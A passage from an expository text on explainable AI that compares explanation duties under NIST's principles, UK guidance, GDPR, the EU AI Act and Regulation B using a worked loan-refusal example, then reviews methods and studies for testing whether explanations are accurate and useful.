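The accounts can also compete when they make different claims about the same cause. Suppose patients use the ward corridor only during the day. The explanation from a tree fitted to past trips might then be that the robot avoids the corridor in the daytime, while the robot's program contains a preference for avoiding patients. Both explanations fit the records. Engineers could decide between them by emptying the corridor at noon, making the lift unavailable and seeing which way the robot goes. If it takes the ward corridor, the tree's explanation was wrong, and a clearer conversation would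 still have given the nurse the wrong reason.

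## From published principles to requirements

When a bank refuses a loan, laws require it to tell the applicant certain things, and regulators and standards bodies advise it on the rest. Most of these laws and guidance documents use the word "explanation" or a similar term, but a letter that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

The applicant in the points example earns $40,000, has made three late payments and has a debt ratio of 36%. They scored 24 points under the bank's formula, and the bank lends only to people with 40 or more.

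### NIST's four principles

NIST's work on explanation is voluntary, and nobody breaks the law by ignoring it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what NIST expects of a system that is meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the people the explanation is for can understand it.
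- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "We refused your loan because you move house too often", although its formula doesn't use addresses. This is still an explanation by NIST's definition. It also meets the meaningful principle if the applicant understands it. Only the accuracy principle rules it out.

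Phillips and colleagues chose the broad definition so that it would cover many kinds of system. The definition also lets a tester report separately whether an explanation exists, whether people understand it and whether it is true. Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition doesn't allow this, because it doesn't count something nobody understands as an explanation.

Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy. A bank might refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it and still correctly describe how it reached that decision.

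### Clear or accurate

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the meaningful and accuracy principles can conflict. A detailed account of a system may be correct but useless to most people, and a short one they can easily follow may leave out much of what the system did. They compare this to a professor of neuroscience who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. NIST therefore allows flexibility in how people measure accuracy.

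In its comments on an earlier draft, Google (2020) argued that a meaningful explanation often has to simplify, generalise or use analogies, and might then fail a literal reading of the accuracy principle. Its extreme case was the language model GPT-3, because nobody could understand an explanation that described how all 175 billion of the model's weights interacted.

Part of this conflict comes from treating incomplete explanations as inaccurate. NIST gives the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which might score poorly for accuracy because it omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it, even though nothing in it is false. "Your three late payments counted most against you" is also a true statement about the bank's formula, although it leaves out income and debt. A summary of GPT-3 is harder to defend as accurate, because researchers may not know which details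 they can leave out without making it false.

### Knowing when not to answer

NIST uses a program that identifies bird species to illustrate two ways a system can exceed its knowledge limits. A picture of an apple is outside the program's domain, so the program should report that it found no bird. If a picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should report that it found a bird but can't identify the species. A lending program designed for individuals might face the first problem with an application from a company, and the second with an individual whose records are mostly missing.

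MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government. In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) doubted that this principle was workable, arguing that a program that has only learned to tell one bird from another has no category for "not a bird" and will label any picture as a bird. If the program can instead give every species a low probability, those probabilities already warn the user, and the principle adds nothing.

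The first half of this objection shows that some existing programs would fail the principle, which isn't a reason to drop it. A designer can add a separate check for whether the picture contains a bird. The second half holds only if the probabilities are reliable, but neural networks sometimes give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the program might give a 99% probability that the apple is a robin.

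Hadjimichael's stronger point is that this principle requires a system to govern its own use, not to explain itself. A program could refuse to classify the apple without giving a reason, or accurately explain its mistaken answer of "robin".

### Purpose and style

NIST describes explanations by their purpose and style. The purpose is why somebody wants the explanation. A developer may want to find a fault, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank complies with the law. Style has three elements:

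- Detail runs from sparse, such as a one-line alert, to extensive, such as a full report.
- Interaction can be declarative, one-way or two-way. A refusal letter is declarative because the applicant can't change the question. A web page where the applicant enters a different income and sees the new result is one-way. In a two-way exchange, the program can also ask the applicant questions.
- Format covers text, speech, graphics and alerts such as sirens or flashing lights.

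More interaction can be worse for the bank. Phillips and colleagues warn that somebody could combine many explanations to work out a company's proprietary methods. An applicant who could vary one entry at a time and see the score would learn every weight in the bank's formula within minutes.

### From "all outputs" to "outputs and/or processes"

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, had proposed stricter principles than those in the final text. The draft's wording, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems*, differs from the final text in all four principles. NIST accepted public comments on the draft until 15 October 2020 (*Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Its *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial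 Intelligence* lists more than 50 responses, including some from Bank of America, Microsoft and the online lender Upstart.

| Principle | 2020 draft | 2021 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for "all outputs" | Reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output, the process or both |
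| Knowledge limits | Designed conditions *or* sufficient confidence | Designed conditions *and* sufficient confidence |

Three of these changes relax the draft. Google had objected that people don't need to know why an app recommended a film they can scroll past. It also thought that a general description of how a system worked was sometimes more useful than reasons for each output. The final text accepts that some systems may not need explanations, and a system can now meet the explanation principle by describing its process. This is a real loss for the refused applicant, because a bank could publish a general account of its lending program, give no reasons for any particular refusal, and still satisfy the principle.

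The change to the knowledge limits principle makes it stricter. The draft's "or" would have allowed a bird classifier to classify an apple if it was confident in its answer.

NIST accepted some other suggestions. Roth (2020), then at the University of Maryland, asked it to count actions as outputs, since a self-driving car acts without giving anyone a recommendation first. The final definition includes actions, so it covers the hospital robot's detour. NIST did not adopt Roth's proposal for a fifth principle, verifiability, under which developers would work out what a system might do in dangerous situations before using it.

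Rudin (2020) complained that NIST's draft assumed a black box with an explanation added afterwards, and treated interpretable models as an afterthought. The draft also wrongly reported that Rudin wanted people to avoid deep neural networks for high-stakes decisions; Rudin recommends interpretable networks for images. NIST corrected this error with wording close to Rudin's, but still describes LIME-style approximations as explanations, which Rudin had asked it not to do.

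Other criticisms apply to both the draft and the final version. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, found little guidance on what an explanation should contain. They suggested covering the model's assumptions, the source of its data and its past performance. They also thought "meaningful" was a poor name for the principle, because an ordinary reader would expect a meaningful explanation to be true. They proposed "user understanding", which describes the principle better.

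The commenters also questioned one of NIST's reasons for wanting explanations, that they build trust. Hadjimichael asked for evidence, noting that millions of people trust route planners that explain nothing. Haga and Vickers added that trust in an unreliable system is undesirable, so explanations should help people trust a system only as much as it deserves. Hadjimichael's proposed definition would serve this purpose, because it counts an explanation as meaningful only if it lets the intended user decide whether to trust the system. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by giving people some from sound systems and some from faulty ones. NIST kept its own definition, which requires only that users understand the explanation.

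NIST hasn't published a new version of the principles since the 2021 report, which its explainability page (2020, last updated in March 2026) still lists as the final version. In 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, which includes "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. In July 2026 NIST released Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, an early draft meant to speed up work on standards. Public documentation of this kind mostly describes a system in general, so an applicant would still need to ask the bank about their own refusal.

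### The UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It asks organisations to be transparent and accountable, to consider the context they work in, and to think about how their system affects individuals and society. It is more specific than NIST's report about what to tell people, and describes six types of explanation:

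- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language. For the applicant, this would be mainly the late payments.
- Responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: what data the bank used for this decision, and what data it used to build the program.
- Fairness: what the bank did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this applicant like similar ones.
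- Safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the program is.
- Impact: how the decision may affect the applicant, and what the bank did to consider such effects.

Each type can describe either the outcome or the process behind it. For fairness, an outcome-based explanation might compare the applicant with others who had similar records, while a process-based one might describe the bank's tests for bias. The guidance recommends that organisations choose which of the six types to put first, based on the field, the decision's impact, the data, the urgency and the audience, and make the others available.

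Only the rationale directly answers the question "Why did you refuse me?" A fairness explanation is often a justification instead. An applicant may want that too, but a bank that sent a page about its bias tests and one vague line about late payments would have left the applicant's question mostly unanswered.

The guidance isn't a statutory code, so a bank can comply with the law in other ways. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's main rule on automated decisions with one that permits more of them. Organisations that make significant automated decisions must give people information about those decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament passed the Act.

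### EU data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates duties that people can enforce in court. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

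Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years, legal scholars disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision.

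The EU's Court of Justice addressed this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more.

The court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, concisely and in a form that the person can understand. The court ruled out two easy ways of complying:

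- Sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, isn't enough.
- Neither is a detailed description of every step in the process, because it wouldn't be concise or intelligible.

It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that with no late payments they would have scored 42 and got the loan.

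Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law can't replace this weighing with a blanket exclusion for trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, so a plausible justification isn't enough. But the court didn't specify how closely an explanation has to match a program that nobody can read. If the bank used a neural network, a decision tree that agreed with it 96% of the time might describe the wrong procedure for this applicant. A counterfactual is safer in that the bank can check it by running the network on the altered application, but it still might not reveal the principles behind the result.

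In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This prevents the agency from claiming that it only produced a number while the lender claims that a person made the decision.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, goes further and applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this includes decisions in which a human is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act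 lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

The applicant can then ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The bank must give this explanation because it uses the system, even if another company built it. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so for a fully automated refusal the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR.

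The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems in July 2026. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but not Article 86, which is in the ninth. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since its original date of 2 August 2026.

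An applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no such system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The bank's argument seems at least as strong, because under the postponed rules a system on the list can still be classified as not high-risk. The Act also exempts many systems that were in use before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly.

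### US notices of reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before the term "explainable AI" came into use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must send a notice, generally within 30 days, that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that they can request them. This rule applies whether a loan officer, a points formula or a neural network makes the decision.

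Regulation B specifically bars the lender from just referring to its internal policies or telling the applicant that they didn't reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary describes how to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it can compare the applicant with people who only just passed. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose that people who only just pass at this bank average $40,000 in income, 0.5 late payments and a debt ratio of 34%.

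| Points from | Applicant | All applicants | Those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Late payments | −18 | −6 | −3 |
| Debt ratio | −18 | −15 | −17 |
| Total, including the 40 everyone starts with | 24 | 44 | 40 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant lost 12 points for late payments, 5 for income and 3 for debt, the same as the SHAP scores in the earlier example. Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant lost 15 points for late payments, 1 for debt and none for income. A bank using the first comparison could properly list low income as the second reason, while a bank using the same formula but the second comparison could leave it out. Choosing a method therefore means choosing a foil, and applicants who just passed are the better foil for somebody who wants to know why they didn't pass.

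The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how a factor counted against them. The sample form that comes with Regulation B includes reasons such as "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". This tells the applicant that late payments mattered, but not that they would still have been refused with only one.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a report or score from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

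### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It describes methods for making machine learning models and AI systems explainable, and helps organisations match the methods to the aims of different groups, such as users and policymakers, throughout a system's life. It is a technical specification (TS), which these bodies can publish when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard.

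ISO/IEC 22989, a standard vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. According to a note in the standard, this answers the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course. The note therefore separates explanation from justification, whereas the UK's fairness type of explanation is partly a justification.

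The specification offers guidance, so an applicant can't demand anything under it. Following it also doesn't create a legal presumption that a bank complies with the EU's AI Act. That presumption comes mainly from following harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself.

### The same refusal under each instrument

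The bank's letter would depend on which of these documents it followed. For Article 86, the example assumes that a loan officer made the final decision.

| Instrument | What the bank might tell the applicant | What counts as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles | "Your three late payments counted most against you." | Any evidence or reasons, which should also be clear and accurate |
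| UK guidance | The same, with the name of someone who can review the decision and a summary of the data used | Answers to several questions about the decision and the organisation |
| GDPR, Article 15 | "We score your income, late payments and debt ratio. With no late payments you would have got the loan." | An intelligible account of the procedure applied to this person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Our program scored you 24, and we need 40. A loan officer relied on that score and refused the loan, mainly because of your late payments." | The part that AI played in a decision, and the decision's main elements |
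| Regulation B | "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" | The principal factors, without how they counted |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nothing directly, since it helps the bank choose a method | The important factors behind a result |

The GDPR letter is most useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, but the Article 86 letter is better for one who suspects that the loan officer never looked at the application.

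### Meeting the duty on paper

A bank can comply with a duty to explain without helping the applicant. In 2017, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one may give them only the appearance of control. An applicant refused for "delinquent credit obligations" might pay off two overdue bills and be refused again because one late payment is still on record.

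Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that lenders also have much discretion over what to disclose, both when they list principal reasons and when they give counterfactuals. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of $72,000, but that is far less useful than hearing about the late payments.

The reasons may also be wrong. In a statement for the US Senate, Rudin called LIME and SHAP untrustworthy. A bank that uses a neural network could fill in its notices with such a tool. Regulation B would forbid any false reasons the tool produced, but the applicant could not detect them, and the bank could do so only by testing the tool.

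One reply is that courts can interpret these duties according to their purpose. Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is "meaningful" under the GDPR only if it helps people exercise their rights. The ruling in C-203/22 is largely consistent with this view, since it connects the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision. A company can no longer comply by sending a formula that the person can't understand.

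Others would rely less on applicants. Hadjimichael suggested that an audit by an outside expert may be more appropriate. Google, which sells AI systems and has an interest in lighter requirements, thought that investigating a harmful output afterwards could do more for accountability than building detailed explanations into every product. An auditor can find a pattern of discrimination that no single letter would reveal, but a later audit doesn't help an applicant who needs a loan now.

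Rudin recommends using a model that people can read. The bank's points formula makes accurate reasons easy to give, because anyone with the formula can check them. The formula wouldn't make a vague notice clearer, but the bank could no longer excuse one by saying that accurate reasons are hard to give.

Even a vague notice can help when the data are wrong. Suppose the three late payments belong to someone else with the same name. If the letter cites late payments, an applicant who has always paid on time will know what to dispute, and their score will rise to 42 once the bank corrects the record. A letter that mentioned only a low score would give them no reason to suspect the error.

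## Testing whether explanations are accurate and useful

A tester can check NIST's explanation principle just by looking for reasons in a system's output. Phillips and colleagues didn't review tests of the knowledge limits principle because they knew of little work on it. Researchers have measured the other two principles, accuracy and meaningfulness, in dozens of ways, often with conflicting results.

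### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Who takes part | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing their own work | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations | The explanations help with this task |
| Human-grounded | People, often not experts, doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict a program's output for invented patients | People can understand and use the explanations |
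| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A researcher counts the rules in a model | The model has a property that should make it easier to understand |

For the first level, they recommend comparing a program's explanations with ones people write, since a doctor might learn more from a colleague's note.

The third level depends on the other two. The number of rules in a model is evidence of how understandable it is only if experiments have shown that people find shorter lists easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting results for many methods on many real tasks, then using machine learning to work out which kinds of task need which kinds of explanation. This would be expensive because every result would need its own study with doctors, lawyers or other experts. In practice, researchers rarely test explanations on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate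 Explainability with Humans* (2025).

### Fidelity scores

Fidelity is the easiest measure of accuracy to calculate because it requires only the outputs of the surrogate and the original model. But the bank's decision tree scored 96% and still made errors on borderline applicants. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, a local surrogate did much worse near the case it was explaining than its average score suggested, because most of the sampled cases were farther away.

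A surrogate can also imitate a model well while omitting what people most want to know about it. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani took a black box that used race and gender and wrote several explanations of it. They asked domain experts whether they would trust the black box enough to deploy it. Only 10% of those who read an explanation that mentioned race and gender said yes, whereas those whose explanations left these features out were very likely to say yes.

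LIME's altered copies of an input often don't look like real data, and developers can exploit this. Phillips and colleagues describe such an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues. A bank could write a program that discriminates against real applicants but detects LIME's artificial ones and treats them fairly. LIME's explanations would then make the program look fair.

### Deleting what the explanation names

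Another way to test accuracy is to remove the features an explanation ranks as important and measure how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only the top features remain.

Removing a feature usually requires replacing it with something else. Suppose two methods explain why the bank refused the applicant who scored 24 points. One compares the applicant with the average, as SHAP does, and ranks late payments first. The other multiplies each weight by the applicant's value and ranks income first, because income adds 20 points while late payments and debt each subtract 18. We can test the methods by replacing each entry and recalculating the score.

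| Entry replaced | New score with zero | Change | New score with the average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 20 | 29 | 5 |
| Late payments | 42 | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| Debt ratio | 42 | 18 | 27 | 3 |

If we replace the inputs with zeros, income matters most and the second method scores better, but if we replace them with averages, late payments matter most and the first method scores better. Neither replacement is neutral. Zero, for example, is a perfect record for late payments but very bad for income. The replacement value acts as a foil, the alternative that the actual case is compared with, so each test favours the method that uses the same foil.

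Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that something similar happens with linear models in general. When the test replaces features with zeros, methods that multiply weights by values get the best possible score. When it adds random noise instead, methods that report only the weights do best. They also ranked more than 15 methods for explaining an image classifier, using over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed depending on which replacement they used.

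Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If a grey square covers a bird's head and the classifier's answer changes, the cause may be the missing head or the square itself. Picard and colleagues found that none of the standard replacements removed enough information while keeping the images reasonably natural. They designed a new replacement for each model, which balanced these two aims better.

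Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this problem by removing the important pixels from the images and then retraining the classifier, so that images with grey squares were no longer unlike its training data. But the retrained classifier is a different model. It might learn to recognise birds by their feet, which would show that the head isn't necessary for the task, but not whether the original classifier relied on it.

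A 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shows that different deletion tests often rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong way of highlighting images that can score higher than leading methods on existing tests.

Some methods are guaranteed to pass certain tests. For example, one test checks whether the feature scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. SHAP scores always do, by definition, so passing this test is no evidence that SHAP divided that difference correctly among the features.

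### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. In each case they compared the resulting saliency maps with those from the properly trained network.

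Two of the methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people could easily have trusted these maps.

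Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird stayed visible after much of the scrambling, but the plus and minus signs showing which pixels counted for or against the label changed almost at once. The method passed or failed depending on whether the researchers took those signs into account.

Passing the randomization test doesn't show that a method is accurate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method that outputs random noise gets an excellent score, because two patches of noise don't resemble each other.

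A good method can also do badly on the scrambling test. Researchers often scramble the last layers of a network first and leave the early ones intact. If the early layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the output can't depend on the grass before or after scrambling, so an accurate map shouldn't highlight it in either case. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, did better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the images instead. They advise against choosing methods by scrambling alone. The test is still useful for catching methods that would produce much the same picture for any network.

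Scrambling a model's weights has also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features inside language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models.

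Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead restricted the autoencoder by fixing parts of it at random values or keeping them close to random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit what the model did, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

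They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features so that they could check the results against the right answer. In the more realistic of two tests, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features. These three still accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, so a standard fidelity score would have made them look fairly successful.

### Whether people understand

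Researchers often measure people's understanding of a system by asking them to predict what it will do. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how a change to the input would affect the output, or what change would produce a particular output. Researchers can compare people's accuracy and speed with and without explanations.

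Forward simulation can be too easy if the explanation gives away the answer. Anyone who reads "three late payments counted heavily against this applicant" will guess that the bank refused the loan. Asking what the program would decide if the same applicant had one late payment better tests whether the reader understands how it treats late payments.

People can also predict a model's output well without being able to tell when it is wrong. In experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants predicted the model's output best when it used few features and they could see its workings. But those who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

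An easier approach is to ask people what they think of an explanation. Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it is satisfying or has enough detail. They offer it alongside measures of people's mental models and their performance with the AI. Used alone, the scale can't detect when someone is confident but mistaken. A nurse who believed the robot's false report about the lift might give that explanation the highest rating.

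Automated scores for written explanations have similar problems. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) found that repetitive text that explains nothing can match or beat real explanations on standard language measures. They propose seven new measures that give higher scores to text that reads like a story, with connected events and causes.

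These measures have their own risk, as one of Cedro and Martens's examples shows. In their story about a loan applicant, the model starts with the amount of credit requested and then weighs the applicant's age against it. They based the story on SHAP scores, which contain no information about the order of the model's steps. The story is easier to read than a list of scores, but the order it describes is made up.

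### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

People who use an AI system to make decisions need to know when to follow it. Suppose a nurse makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a program that is right in 80 of them.

| | Follows the program when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Nurse's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |

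With the explanations, the nurse followed the program more often, whether it was right or wrong, and caught two of its mistakes instead of ten. Researchers who measured only accuracy would miss this drop, because the nurse's accuracy didn't change, and would conclude that the explanations did nothing. Those who measured only agreement would also miss it, and might conclude that the explanations had built useful trust.

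The results of this type of test depend on how often the program makes mistakes. If it is wrong half the time in a study, sceptical participants will do better, but the same scepticism would do harm with a program that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a pattern like the nurse's in experiments on three tasks. Working with an AI system improved people's accuracy, but explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

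*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for answers from a language model. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions were useful warnings, although they would lower an explanation's score on most measures of quality.

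People may also not read explanations carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online study often spent little time on them. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), however, reports that flawed explanations affected how much 136 participants relied on an AI system and how well they performed with it.

### What the combined results show

Experiments differ in their tasks, programs and explanations, so several teams have pooled results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Providing explanations made no clear difference.

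In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) looked more directly at what explanations add. Haag analysed 33 studies of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine, and measured effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
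| AI with explanations against AI without them (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.52 would move a typical person from the middle of the unaided group to about the 70th percentile. An effect of 0.09 would move a typical person from the middle of the group using the AI without explanations to about the 54th percentile. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's predictions. It is unclear from the well-run studies whether explanations add anything on average, and the largest reported gains come from the weakest studies.

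The type of explanation didn't clearly matter either. The effect was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which covered only nine articles, also found little benefit from adding explanations to AI advice.

An average near zero can hide both benefits and harms. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest that human learning helps explain the difference. They reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that most never told participants whether their decisions were right. A typical study had one session of 30 decisions and no practice. These conditions give people little chance to learn to recognise when an AI's explanation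 is a sign of trouble.

When participants got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

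The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the results are correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where laws require explanations. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

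None of these analyses measures everything an explanation is for. Haag counted only correct decisions and left out studies in which people saw explanations afterwards and could learn from them. If an applicant uses a refusal letter to find an error in their credit record, that benefit wouldn't appear in any of these figures.

### How well people explain themselves

Knowing how good people's explanations are helps in deciding how good an AI system's need to be. Phillips and colleagues compared people's explanations of their own decisions with NIST's four principles and found that the explanations meet the principles only to a limited extent.

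The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review of such research. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected them. The study works like the hint tests on language models.

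In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

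Phillips and colleagues also note that experts' skills become automatic with practice, which makes the skills harder to put into words, and that having to explain a judgement can make it less accurate. They add that jurors misunderstand most of the ways forensic scientists explain their evidence. People are a little better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. They are bad at ranking their own ability against other people's, but their confidence in a particular judgement predicts better than chance whether it is right.

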